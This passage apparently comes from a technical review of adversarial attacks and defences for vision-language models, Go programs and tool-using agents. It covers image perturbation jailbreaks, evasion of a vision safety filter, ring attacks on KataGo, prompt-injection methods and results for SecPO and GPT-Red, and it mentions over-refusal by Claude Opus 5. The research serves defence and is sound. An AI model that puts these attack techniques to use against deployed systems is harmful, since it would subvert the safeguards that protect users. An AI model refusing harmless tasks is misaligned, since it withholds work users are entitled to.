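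LLaVA, the open model that researchers use for most of these tests, joins CLIP's image encoder to the language model Vicuna. LLaVA-1.5 divides a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 squares. The encoder produces an embedding for each square, and a small projection network converts these embeddings into vectors like the ones Vicuna uses for words. The first stage of training adjusts only the projection, using pictures with captions. The second trains the projection and the language model together to follow instructions about pictures. The encoder's weights stay fixed in both stages.

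Users can't type a perturbed embedding, but they can upload a picture that produces one. The picture has 338,688 colour values, and the gradient runs back from the reply through the language model, the projection and the encoder to every one of them. An attacker can therefore use the same search as on CIFAR-10, with a sentence in place of the class label:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; -\sum_t \log P_\theta\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x+\delta,\, p\big)$$

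Here *p* is the user's prompt and *y* is a correct caption or answer. All four conditions behind Madry's formula hold again for tasks with a known right answer, like these. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that altered pictures could override a model's alignment at a time when text attacks often failed.

### Two ways to train the encoder

Chengzhi Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA in 2022 to make CLIP robust as a classifier. It is adversarial training with phrases as the classes:

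$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{CE}\big(\cos(F_\theta(x+\delta), T(t_1)),\, \dots,\, \cos(F_\theta(x+\delta), T(t_K));\; y\big)\Big]$$

*F* is the image encoder, *T* is the frozen text encoder, *t*ₖ is the phrase for class *k*, and CE is the usual classification loss. Suppose a picture of a cat has a similarity of 0.25 with "a photo of a cat" and 0.22 with "a photo of a dog". CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before turning them into probabilities, which gives "cat" a probability of 95%. If an attack changes the similarities to 0.21 and 0.23, the probability of "cat" falls to 12% and the loss is 2.1. Training then moves the attacked picture's embedding back towards that of "a photo of a cat".

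TeCoA cares only about which phrase is closest. A language model needs more, since a user may ask about the cat's colour or the sign behind it, and TeCoA's training is free to discard such details. Christian Schlarmann and colleagues dropped the labels altogether in *Robust CLIP* (2024), whose method also goes by the name FARE:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|F_\theta(x+\delta) - F_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

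Training teaches the new encoder to match the embedding that the original, frozen CLIP gives the unaltered picture. An attack searches for the perturbation that moves the new encoder's embedding furthest from that target, and training then reduces the distance. Activation consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues later used against sycophancy, has almost the same loss, but with a prompt wrapped in extra text instead of a perturbed picture.

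Because the training target comes from the original CLIP, a language model trained on CLIP's embeddings can usually use the new encoder's output too. A developer can then swap the encoders without changing anything else. However, the loss treats all directions of change equally, regardless of how much each affects the language model, so a small remaining shift could still change an answer.

### What the swap achieves

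Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared these encoders inside the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026). They retrained each encoder on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions, using attacks of up to 4/255, so the figures are not those of the original papers. CIDEr, the caption score, measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people. It isn't a percentage and can exceed 100. The table averages scores over two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets.

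| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | Answers, clean | Answers, 2/255 | Answers, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 102.4 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 55.3% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| TeCoA | 64.7 | 26.6 | 20.9 | 43.0% | 26.1% | 21.3% |
| Robust CLIP | 82.7 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 48.1% | 29.0% | 23.6% |
| Dual fine-tuning | 80.8 | 41.5 | 32.7 | 47.5% | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Robust CLIP's robustness carries over when it is used as the image encoder in LLaVA. As a standalone classifier, Robust CLIP averages 58.3% accuracy over 11 datasets on clean images and 37.7% under attacks of size 2/255, retaining about 65% of its clean accuracy. Inside LLaVA, it retains 60% of its clean performance on question answering and 47% on captioning. The comparison is rough because the attacks differ between tasks, but the robust encoder still helped even though LLaVA's language model, Vicuna, was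 not trained on perturbed images.

Robust CLIP beats TeCoA in every column, as one would expect if class labels are too poor a guide. Dual fine-tuning, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, keeps Robust CLIP's distance and adds a term for captions:

$$\max\big(\cos(F_\theta(x+\delta), T(c^-)) - \cos(F_\theta(x+\delta), T(c^+)) + 0.2,\; 0\big)$$

Here *c*⁺ is the picture's own caption and *c*⁻ is the most similar caption from another picture in the same batch. If the attacked picture has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with the other, the term is 0.15. It reaches zero only when the first similarity exceeds the second by 0.2.

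The improvement over Robust CLIP is about two points on captions and one on questions, with a slight loss on clean pictures. It is largest on COCO captions, which resemble the training captions. Most of the robustness comes from the training term that measures distance to the original CLIP. When Wang and colleagues trained with that term alone, the caption score at 2/255 was 39.2, compared with 30.1 for the caption term alone.

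### A cheap test for choosing an encoder

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue that an encoder that must stay close to CLIP's embeddings can become only moderately robust. They propose choosing the most robust encoder available and training LLaVA with it from the start, which gives up the convenience of swapping a new encoder into an already trained model.

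That raises the question of which encoder to choose, since training a multimodal model on each candidate takes a lot of computation. Their diagnostic learns a single matrix *W* that translates a robust encoder's embeddings φᵣ into CLIP's embeddings φ꜀:

$$\min_W\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[1 - \cos(W\phi_r(x),\, \phi_c(x))\big]$$

The translation lets the robust encoder classify pictures by comparing them with CLIP's phrases. Malik and colleagues then attack the encoder at 1/255 and measure its accuracy. If one matrix is enough for the translation, the encoder must already hold the kind of information that CLIP's phrases describe, and LLaVA's projection, which does a similar job, should be able to use it.

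Several of the encoders tested, such as ViT-B/16, were adversarially trained only on ImageNet. The AdvXL encoders, which came from another group, were first adversarially trained at a far larger scale on web images paired with text, and then on ImageNet. After translation, the AdvXL encoders classified attacked images well across many datasets, while the ImageNet-only encoders did much worse.

The prediction held when Malik and colleagues built full models, but they did this with only three of the encoders in the diagnostic, two of them from the AdvXL family. The diagnostic has therefore separated good candidates from a poor one. We don't yet know whether it can rank two good candidates.

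### Results with large-scale adversarial pretraining

The next two tables give Malik and colleagues' averages for the same captioning and question-answering datasets, with 500 pictures from each. The "strong" column uses the same limit as the column before it but a more thorough attack, which tries again on pictures where earlier attempts failed. AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder from the AdvXL project that skipped the ImageNet stage, is the same size as the CLIP encoder in LLaVA.

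| Encoder (captions) | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Robust CLIP | 87.6 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 36.6 | 20.3 | 7.3 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 73.6 | 56.3 | 34.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 |

| Encoder (answers) | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 54.6% | 14.0% | 12.5% | 0% |
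| Robust CLIP | 48.5% | 30.9% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 36.6% | 26.1% | 19.1% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G | 45.8% | 35.2% | 27.6% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 51.9% | 43.0% | 32.5% | 25.9% |

AdvXLCLIP-L outperforms Robust CLIP on both attacked and clean images, which is unusual because improving performance on one normally reduces it on the other. Its advantage also held in OpenFlamingo, which connects the encoder to a different language model in a different way. Attacks at 8/255 that aimed to produce a particular caption mostly succeeded against Robust CLIP but seldom against AdvXLCLIP-L.

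These figures depend heavily on the attack used. Robust CLIP's caption score falls from 39.0 to 13.0 under the stronger attack, even though both attacks are allowed the same changes to the image.

### Whether closeness to CLIP is the obstacle

Robust CLIP and the AdvXL encoders differ in several ways that could explain the large gap between them. One is whether the language model was trained with the new encoder, which lets it adapt. Malik and colleagues fully fine-tuned the language model with each encoder, and the COCO caption score under the strong attack was 18.0 with Robust CLIP and 47.1 with AdvXL-G. So retraining the language model does not explain the gap.

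The amount of adversarial training is harder to rule out as an explanation. Robust CLIP is an ordinary encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet, whereas AdvXL was trained against attacks throughout its pretraining on web data. ViT-B/16, which was trained only on ImageNet and not constrained to resemble CLIP, did worse than Robust CLIP under the strong attack, although it is also a smaller network. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, removing the distance term also made the encoder less robust. Staying close to CLIP therefore seems to help when there is little data. It may well limit robustness at larger scale, but these results don't isolate that effect, because no encoder in the comparison was both trained at AdvXL's scale and kept close to CLIP.

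Malik and colleagues also conclude that scale would not have been enough without the text in AdvXL's pretraining. Their evidence for this is weaker, because the encoders trained without text had also seen far fewer pictures, so the comparison can't separate the effect of text from that of scale. Testing an encoder adversarially trained on web pictures alone would settle the question.

Adding a robust encoder to an ordinary one adds little robustness. Some multimodal models process each picture with two encoders, and Malik and colleagues tested this design with AdvXL-G and the original CLIP. Under attacks of size 8/255, the pair had a COCO caption score of 10.9, compared with 75.6 for AdvXL-G alone and 8.4 for CLIP alone. The attacker needs to disrupt only the weaker encoder, because the language model uses the output of both.

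An attack's success also depends on the encoder. Images altered to attack the CLIP version of LLaVA lowered that version's COCO score to 2.0 but left the AdvXL-G version at 109.8, almost its clean score, though both used the same language model. Most of the weakness therefore lies in the encoder, which explains why replacing it alone helps so much.

### Adversarial training of the whole model

After adding a robust encoder, a developer can also train the rest of the model on adversarially perturbed images. Malik and colleagues did this in LLaVA's second training stage. For each image, they used a three-step search to find a perturbation of up to 4/255 that made the correct reply less likely, then trained the projection and language model to give that reply anyway.

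This training, starting from AdvXLCLIP-L, raised the caption score under the strong attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean images, the caption score fell to 92.1 and question accuracy to 49.4%. Unfreezing the encoder during this training lowered the caption score under attack to 35.1, probably because a short run with a weak search undid some of the pretraining.

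The same procedure failed when it started from the original CLIP. The clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, accuracy on clean questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and performance under the strong attack stayed at about zero. Another group working at the same time saw the same failure. Malik and colleagues conclude that this kind of training must start with a robust encoder.

Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it kept CLIP's weights frozen. The language model had to learn the right reply from embeddings that an attacker could move almost anywhere. Those embeddings often can't have held the information needed for the reply, so the language model would have learned to rely less on images. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if CLIP's weights were trained, which is how Robust CLIP gets its improvement.

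### Jailbreaks through pictures

None of these encoders was trained against jailbreaks, but Malik and colleagues tested them by pairing altered pictures with about 1,200 prompts that tend to draw out toxic language. They then counted the replies that an automatic classifier labeled toxic.

| Encoder | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| Robust CLIP | 274 | 299 | 626 |
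| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, model trained on attacks | 196 | 252 | 261 |

When the attacker could change each colour value by up to 16/255 of its range, the best version cut toxic replies by about two thirds. Robust CLIP did nearly as well at that limit, but it was worse than no defence at 128/255, or half the range, where the picture looks plainly damaged.

The table has no row for unaltered pictures, and some of these prompts would draw toxic replies with any picture or none, so it's impossible to tell how many of the 196 came from the attack. The figures for the original CLIP also fall between 16/255 and 64/255. A worst-case measure can't fall as the limit rises, because every picture allowed at the lower limit is also allowed at the higher one, so the search missed stronger attacks. Toxic language is also easier to count than usable help with something dangerous,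 so the result is weak evidence about the kind of jailbreak that Constitutional Classifiers guard against.

### What it costs on ordinary pictures

The average scores don't show where robust encoders lose most. On TextVQA, which requires the model to read words in photographs, accuracy on clean pictures is 42.9% with the original CLIP, 31.0% with Robust CLIP, 22.6% with AdvXL-G and 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L. Letters are made of fine detail, and adversarial training teaches an encoder to ignore many fine details. With Robust CLIP, LLaVA also makes more mistakes about whether an object is in the picture, scoring 77.1 on a test of this, against 86.4 with the original CLIP. AdvXLCLIP-L loses much less, scoring 84.8 after adversarial training of the whole model.

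Fog and reduced contrast hurt captioning more with the robust encoders than with the original CLIP. Going from the mildest artificial fog to the heaviest lowers the COCO caption score by 14% with the original CLIP, 84% with Robust CLIP and 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L. With reduced contrast, the losses are 31%, 94% and 95%. The CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench failed in fog in the same way, so this weakness seems to carry over in the weights along with the robustness. However, the AdvXL encoders hold up better than CLIP against some other kinds of image damage, such as JPEG compression.

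A developer who can't accept these losses might keep the original encoder and add random noise to each input picture. Malik and colleagues found that this raised LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust encoders, with little loss on clean pictures. The noise moved the embeddings of attacked pictures back towards the clean ones, raising their average similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. It still helped when the attacker expected noise and averaged over many noisy copies. But they state that the defence does not hold against a fully informed attacker, and unlike Cohen and colleagues' smoothing, it has no certified guarantee.

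### Tests of open models without a defence

A weak attack can make an undefended model look robust. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) tested the larger, 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision on 500 questions about photographs. LLaVA's accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 79.0% at 8/255. Malik and colleagues tested the smaller LLaVA on the same kind of question and measured a fall from 75.5% to 26.3%, and to zero under the strong attack.

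The difference comes mostly from the testing. Fox and colleagues used 5 to 30 search steps, compared with 100 in the other evaluation, and counted an answer as correct if it contained the right one or was part of it. At their highest limit, 255/255, the attacker can replace the whole picture, yet LLaVA still scored 51.4%. Some questions can be answered by guessing, but a good search should have lowered the score further.

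Fox and colleagues also report that Llama 3.2 Vision lost less accuracy than LLaVA under the heaviest attacks, and suggest that its design or its much larger training set may have helped. This is doubtful. Llama started at 42.8%, far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, a gap they attribute mainly to their own set-up. Because it already got most answers wrong, it had less accuracy to lose. Its accuracy was also higher at 128/255 than at 8/255, which is another sign that the search missed the worst case.

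Safety filters that process images are vulnerable to the same attacks. Fox and colleagues cite Meta's own test of Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model that screens conversations about images. Perturbations of 8/255 raised the share of harmful content it misclassified from 21% to 70%, and Meta recommended adversarial training before deployment.

### Text in the prompt and text in the picture

Typed jailbreaks never pass through the image encoder, and there is no reason to expect a robust encoder to stop an attack that uses an ordinary, unperturbed picture. Fox and colleagues describe a study in which unperturbed pictures related to a harmful request raised the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 by more than 30% on average. The language model's safety training had covered text, and the pictures bypassed it.

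Adversarial training also does not train an encoder to ignore a readable instruction in an image, such as a line of text in a screenshot. It rewards the encoder for giving the same embedding before and after a slight change to the image. A readable instruction is part of the image's content, so the correct embedding includes it. AdvXLCLIP-L reads text better than Robust CLIP, so it would probably pass the instruction on to the language model more reliably.

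## Agents that play games or use tools

An agent acts over many steps, and any input it receives along the way can carry an attack, from an opponent's move to a line of text in an email. Go is a good place to start because an attack succeeds if it wins the game, whereas someone has to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. The best programs play far above human level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. It won 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs can beat it. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until it is too late to prevent their capture. One member of the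 team learned to use this strategy without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo chooses each move by combining a neural network with a search through likely continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move. KataGo needs only 64 visits to play at a superhuman level, and it used 4,096 in the games it lost to the adversary.

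FAR.AI, a research non-profit involved in the work, explained in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that it had expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit because their main purpose is to withstand an opponent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) lists further advantages for the defender. The attacker can make only legal moves, and a program loses nothing by becoming robust, whereas robust image classifiers lose accuracy on unaltered pictures. People can also explain the ring attack to a novice in a few words.

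### Three defences, and new attackers against each

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training new adversaries against each one. These adversaries could query the defended network on any position but could not see its weights.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
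| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on attack positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

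KataGo's developer built the first defence. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games started from positions typical of the ring attack, and the resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. The new adversaries found other forms of the ring attack. One of them, trained with 6% of the computation used to train KataGo, found an unrelated attack called the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The developer added examples of both attacks to the training in February 2024. The May 2024 network still lost more than half its games to another ring attack, even when it searched about a thousand times as much as it needs to for superhuman play.

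The second defence is close to Madry's min-max formula. The team trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. With 256 visits, each new KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on. But the last adversary, trained with 26% as much computation as the last KataGo, still beat it in 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% as much, won 81% of games at 512 visits.

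All these adversaries used rings, and the rings differed mainly in size, position and the stones inside them. People find every version about equally easy to handle, but KataGo seems to have learned each one as a separate problem. Language models trained against misleading hints had a similar weakness when the hint moved to a new place in the prompt. KataGo's training did help, though, since the separately trained adversary won only 4% of games once KataGo had 4,096 visits. Training that adversary further did not improve its results.

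The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. The layers of a convolutional network combine information from neighbouring points, and KataGo's developer suspected that this makes the network judge a group of stones piece by piece and so misjudge a large ring. In a vision transformer, any part of the board can use information directly from any other. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch and estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. With twice as many visits, it still lost 78% of its games to an adapted ring attack. Even the original adversary, with no further training, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

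That leaves the training process as a likely cause. These programs learn by playing against themselves, so they rarely face an opponent that exploits a mistake both sides make. The team did not test this explanation directly.

Defenses in Go failed much as they had for image classifiers, even though the conditions should have suited the defender better. Training stopped the attacks it included, but a new attacker then won with a fraction of the defender's computation. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough variety of attacks might still work, because defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. In their nine rounds, though, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

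### What counts as success in a prompt injection

Any email, web page or file that an agent reads for a user can contain an injected instruction. The agent should do what it would have done without the injected text, and developers can see what it would have done by running it on the same input with that text removed.

Prompt injection fits Madry's formula more closely than a jailbreak does. The user's request and the clean data are the original input *x*, the injected text is the change δ, and the response to *x* is the known answer *y*. As with jailbreaks, δ has no natural limit, and searching for it is slow.

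When the attacker wants a specific action, a program can check the agent's records to see whether the agent took it. AgentDojo, a widely used test, counts an attack as successful if the agent calls the tool the attacker wanted. Testers also count how many of the users' tasks the agent completes.

Written answers are harder to score. SEP, a test of instruction following, pairs each injected instruction with a word that should appear in the output only if the model obeys. Chen and colleagues read 1,024 outputs by hand and found that this rule had wrongly counted 67 as successful attacks, for instance because "indicate" contains "cat". They switched to nine votes from three language models, all of which had to agree, and found no errors in the same sample.

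### StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign

A language model receives its whole input as one string of tokens, so nothing forces it to treat an email differently from its user's request. Sizhe Chen, the first author of SecPO, was also first author of three earlier defences against this confusion. StruQ (2025) puts untrusted data in a separate message type. The surrounding software prevents text in the data from being marked as the user's message, and fine-tuning teaches the model to follow only instructions outside the data. SecAlign (2025) uses preference training.

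Meta-SecAlign (2025), the third, builds its training examples without human labels:

1. Take a request that comes with some data, such as an article to summarise.
2. Take the request from another example and insert it at the start or end of the data, using a fixed template.
3. Have the original model answer the clean version. This is the preferred response, *y*₊.
4. Have it answer the inserted request alone. This is the rejected response, *y*₋.

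Training then lowers the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log\frac{f_\theta(y_+ \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{f_{\theta_0}(y_+ \mid x_{\text{inj}})} - \beta \log\frac{f_\theta(y_- \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{f_{\theta_0}(y_- \mid x_{\text{inj}})}\Big)$$

Here *x*_inj is the input with the injection, θ₀ is the weights before training, β is a constant set to 0.1, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours *y*₊ over *y*₋ more strongly than the original model did on the same injected input. Meta-SecAlign did very well against fixed injections but failed against most adaptive ones. Chen and colleagues blame the loss and the weak attacks used in training, and SecPO changes both.

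### A better reference point

A better standard of comparison than the original model, which obeys injections, would be an ideal model that responds to the injected input exactly as the original responds to the clean one. Nobody has such a model, but during training a developer has both the original model and the clean input, and can compute those responses directly. SecPO puts them in the denominators:

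$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log\frac{f_\theta(y_+ \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{f_{\theta_0}(y_+ \mid x_{\text{clean}})} - \beta \log\frac{f_\theta(y_- \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{f_{\theta_0}(y_- \mid x_{\text{clean}})}\Big)$$

Some invented numbers show the difference. Let a model's lead be the logarithm of how many times more likely it makes *y*₊ than *y*₋. Suppose the original model has a lead of 30 on the clean input and −20 on the injected one, so the injection works on it, and that some training raises the lead on the injected input to 10. DPO compares this new lead with the original model's lead on the injected input, so the value inside σ is 0.1 × (10 − (−20)) = 3, the loss is only 0.05, and the gradient is small. SecPO uses the original model's lead on the clean input instead, which gives a value of 0.1 × (10 − 30) = −2, a loss of 2.13, and a gradient about 19 times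 as large in the same direction.

If an injection barely affects the original model, the two losses have about equal influence on training, so SecPO concentrates on the injections that work best. Chen and colleagues also prove that SecPO matches an idealised training objective, but the proof relies on an assumption about preferences, and they don't show that their data meets it.

Robust CLIP and activation consistency training use the same kind of target, and CAPO does in part. This kind of target seems to work for images, sycophancy, jailbreaks and injections, perhaps because it can serve as *y* where there is no label.

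### Attacks generated during training

SecPO's adversarial training minimises the loss over attacks found against the current model:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{inj}} \sim \mathcal{D}_k}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecPO}}\big], \qquad \mathcal{D}_k = \text{attacks found against } f_{\theta_k}$$

At training step *k*, a search for the set 𝒟ₖ replaces the "max" in Madry's formula. The search uses PAIR, in which one language model proposes injections, the model in training responds, and a judge model scores from 1 to 10 how far the response follows the injection. Eight parallel searches run for 30 rounds, giving 240 tries per example. Training uses the injection with the highest score, rather than directly maximising the loss.

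GCG needed about a thousand times as many evaluations to find one attack, although each try here takes more computation because the model writes a whole response. Training on 19,157 examples involves about 4.6 million tries. For Llama 3.1 8B, this took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors, or 288 processor-hours. This excludes computation for the attacker and judge, which were Gemini models accessed over the internet.

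The team also trained a larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, on the injections already found against Llama instead of searching for new ones. They call this offline adversarial training, and it took 56 processor-hours.

### Results on unseen attacks

The next table gives attack success rates on 1,024 SEP examples. Genetic and TAP are searches that get up to 800 tries per example. For PISmith, the team trained a new attacker model against each defended model and gave it ten tries. The fourth column shows results from training on the stronger attacks while keeping the DPO loss, and the last shows results from using the SecPO loss too.

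| Model and attack | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | Stronger attacks | Stronger attacks and SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Genetic | 100% | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama, TAP | 100% | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama, PISmith | 98.7% | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, Genetic | 100% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen, TAP | 100% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen, PISmith | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

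Both changes helped on every line. None of the three attacks appeared in training, but Genetic and TAP closely resemble PAIR, since in all of them a language model rewrites injections in response to scores. The PISmith result is stronger evidence because that attacker trained against the finished defence, much as the new Go adversaries did, although it was a small model with 4 billion parameters. GCG, which produces a very different kind of text, succeeded 5.8% of the time against the Llama version.

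The models' usefulness hardly changed. Their average score on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following rose from 46.9% to 47.5% for Llama and from 88.9% to 89.1% for Qwen.

The training examples were single requests with some data attached and involved no tools or sequences of actions, but Chen and colleagues found that the protection extended to agents. On AgentDojo, they ran fixed attacks on 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and the adaptive Genetic attack on 80 of them.

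| Model | Fixed attacks | Up to 800 adaptive tries | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B, no defence | 26.9% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.2% | 78.8% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, SecPO | 0.0% | 8.8% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 90.0% | 95.9% |

The 8.8% success rate comes from seven successes in 80, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6% to 17.2%, so the gap between SecPO and GPT-5.5 is little evidence of a real difference. The drop from Meta-SecAlign is far too large to be due to chance. On DTaP, a set of 1,838 fixed but difficult attacks on agents, the success rate fell from 45.9% with Meta-SecAlign to 7.6% with SecPO.

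SecPO also stopped instructions written inside pictures, which a robust image encoder lets through. The language model had learned to ignore instructions in data, and this carried over to images. An adaptive attack using such pictures succeeded against Meta-SecAlign on 77% to 100% of targets, depending on the attacker's goal, but never succeeded against SecPO in up to 1,600 tries per target.

### Where SecPO still fails

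Most attacks that still work present the unwanted action as a step the user's task requires. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also finished what the user had asked for, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

Some of the protection depends on the agent knowing which text is untrusted. Chen and colleagues also assume that attackers can't see the model's weights, although the team has published them. They tested two attacks that need the weights, but only on the smaller model. They also switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning for the main experiments. But the same saved injections did help SecOPD, another team member's recipe for reasoning models, with attack success on DTaP falling from 48.4% to 15.5%.

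Users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in the data, such as the installation steps in a project's documentation. Chen and colleagues train the model to ignore injected instructions and leave open how it could follow the ones that fit the user's request. Similarly, training against misleading hints made models ignore correct hints too. SecPO's agents still use ordinary information in the data. In AgentDyn, where the next step often depends on what a tool returns, the Qwen agent completed 71.7% of 60 harmless tasks both before and after training.

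### What OpenAI reports about its own agents

Companies have also used adversarial training on publicly available agents, and most of what they publish about it is their own measurements. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections against the agent in its Atlas browser. Before choosing an injection, this attacker can test it in a simulator and read the agent's response, including reasoning that outsiders never see. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that succeed, and by December 2025 all Atlas users had a version trained this way. The company gave no attack success rates and wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

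*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) gives much more detail. OpenAI trained the GPT-Red model to attack other models, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. GPT-Red is allowed to change one tool response or a few unprotected files, and it can test its attack on the defender before submitting it. It earns a reward when a valid attack succeeds. The defenders train at the same time and earn rewards for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, which discourages them from simply refusing.

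In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Against a varied group of defenders, it had to look for each one's weakness. This fits the suspicion that Go programs keep their blind spots when they practise only against themselves.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and reports these results:

- On the attacks and task types it had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%.
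- When GPT-Red attacked it in scenarios from a 2025 public contest, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded.
- It resisted every attack that people had written for that contest, after a manual check removed one scoring error.
- On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, where the user tries to override the developer's instructions, OpenAI claims six times fewer failures, and The Hacker News (2026) gives GPT-5.5 as the model it was compared with.

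The first result is the least favorable to GPT-5.6 and probably the most informative, because OpenAI trained the model on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. The contest attacks, by contrast, were fixed texts from the year before, and the figure below 4% comes from the attacker that supplied the training data. In Go, each defended KataGo also did well against the adversary it had trained on. Training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

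Outside measurements suggest that OpenAI's models have improved. Chen and colleagues measured an 11.3% success rate for adaptive attacks on GPT-5.5 in AgentDojo, and they cite another group's result of 86% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI has used forerunners of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.5 was tested with reasoning on and GPT-5.2 with it off, so adversarial training may explain only part of the difference.

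Attack success rates don't measure whether a model still completes harmless tasks. DTaP attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5, but Claude Opus 5 completed only 70.0% of AgentDyn's harmless tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. Excessive refusals were a large part of the reason for its lower completion rate.

### One attempt and many

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured the effect of repeated attempts in 21 scenarios where a language model attacks an agent, sees the response and tries again. The agent remembers nothing from earlier rounds. With the same attackers and agents, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds.

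Repetition alone could account for much of that increase. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 tries would succeed 14% of the time. Learning from the responses also helps. When Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker a fixed number of queries, it succeeded more often by refining one attack than by making separate attempts.

The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's figure of under 4%, which is an average over attempts. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 46% of the time. If all the successes came from a few weak scenarios, further attempts would add little. Weaknesses do cluster this way. Across the 21 scenarios, attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. The choice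 of attacker also matters, since three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone.

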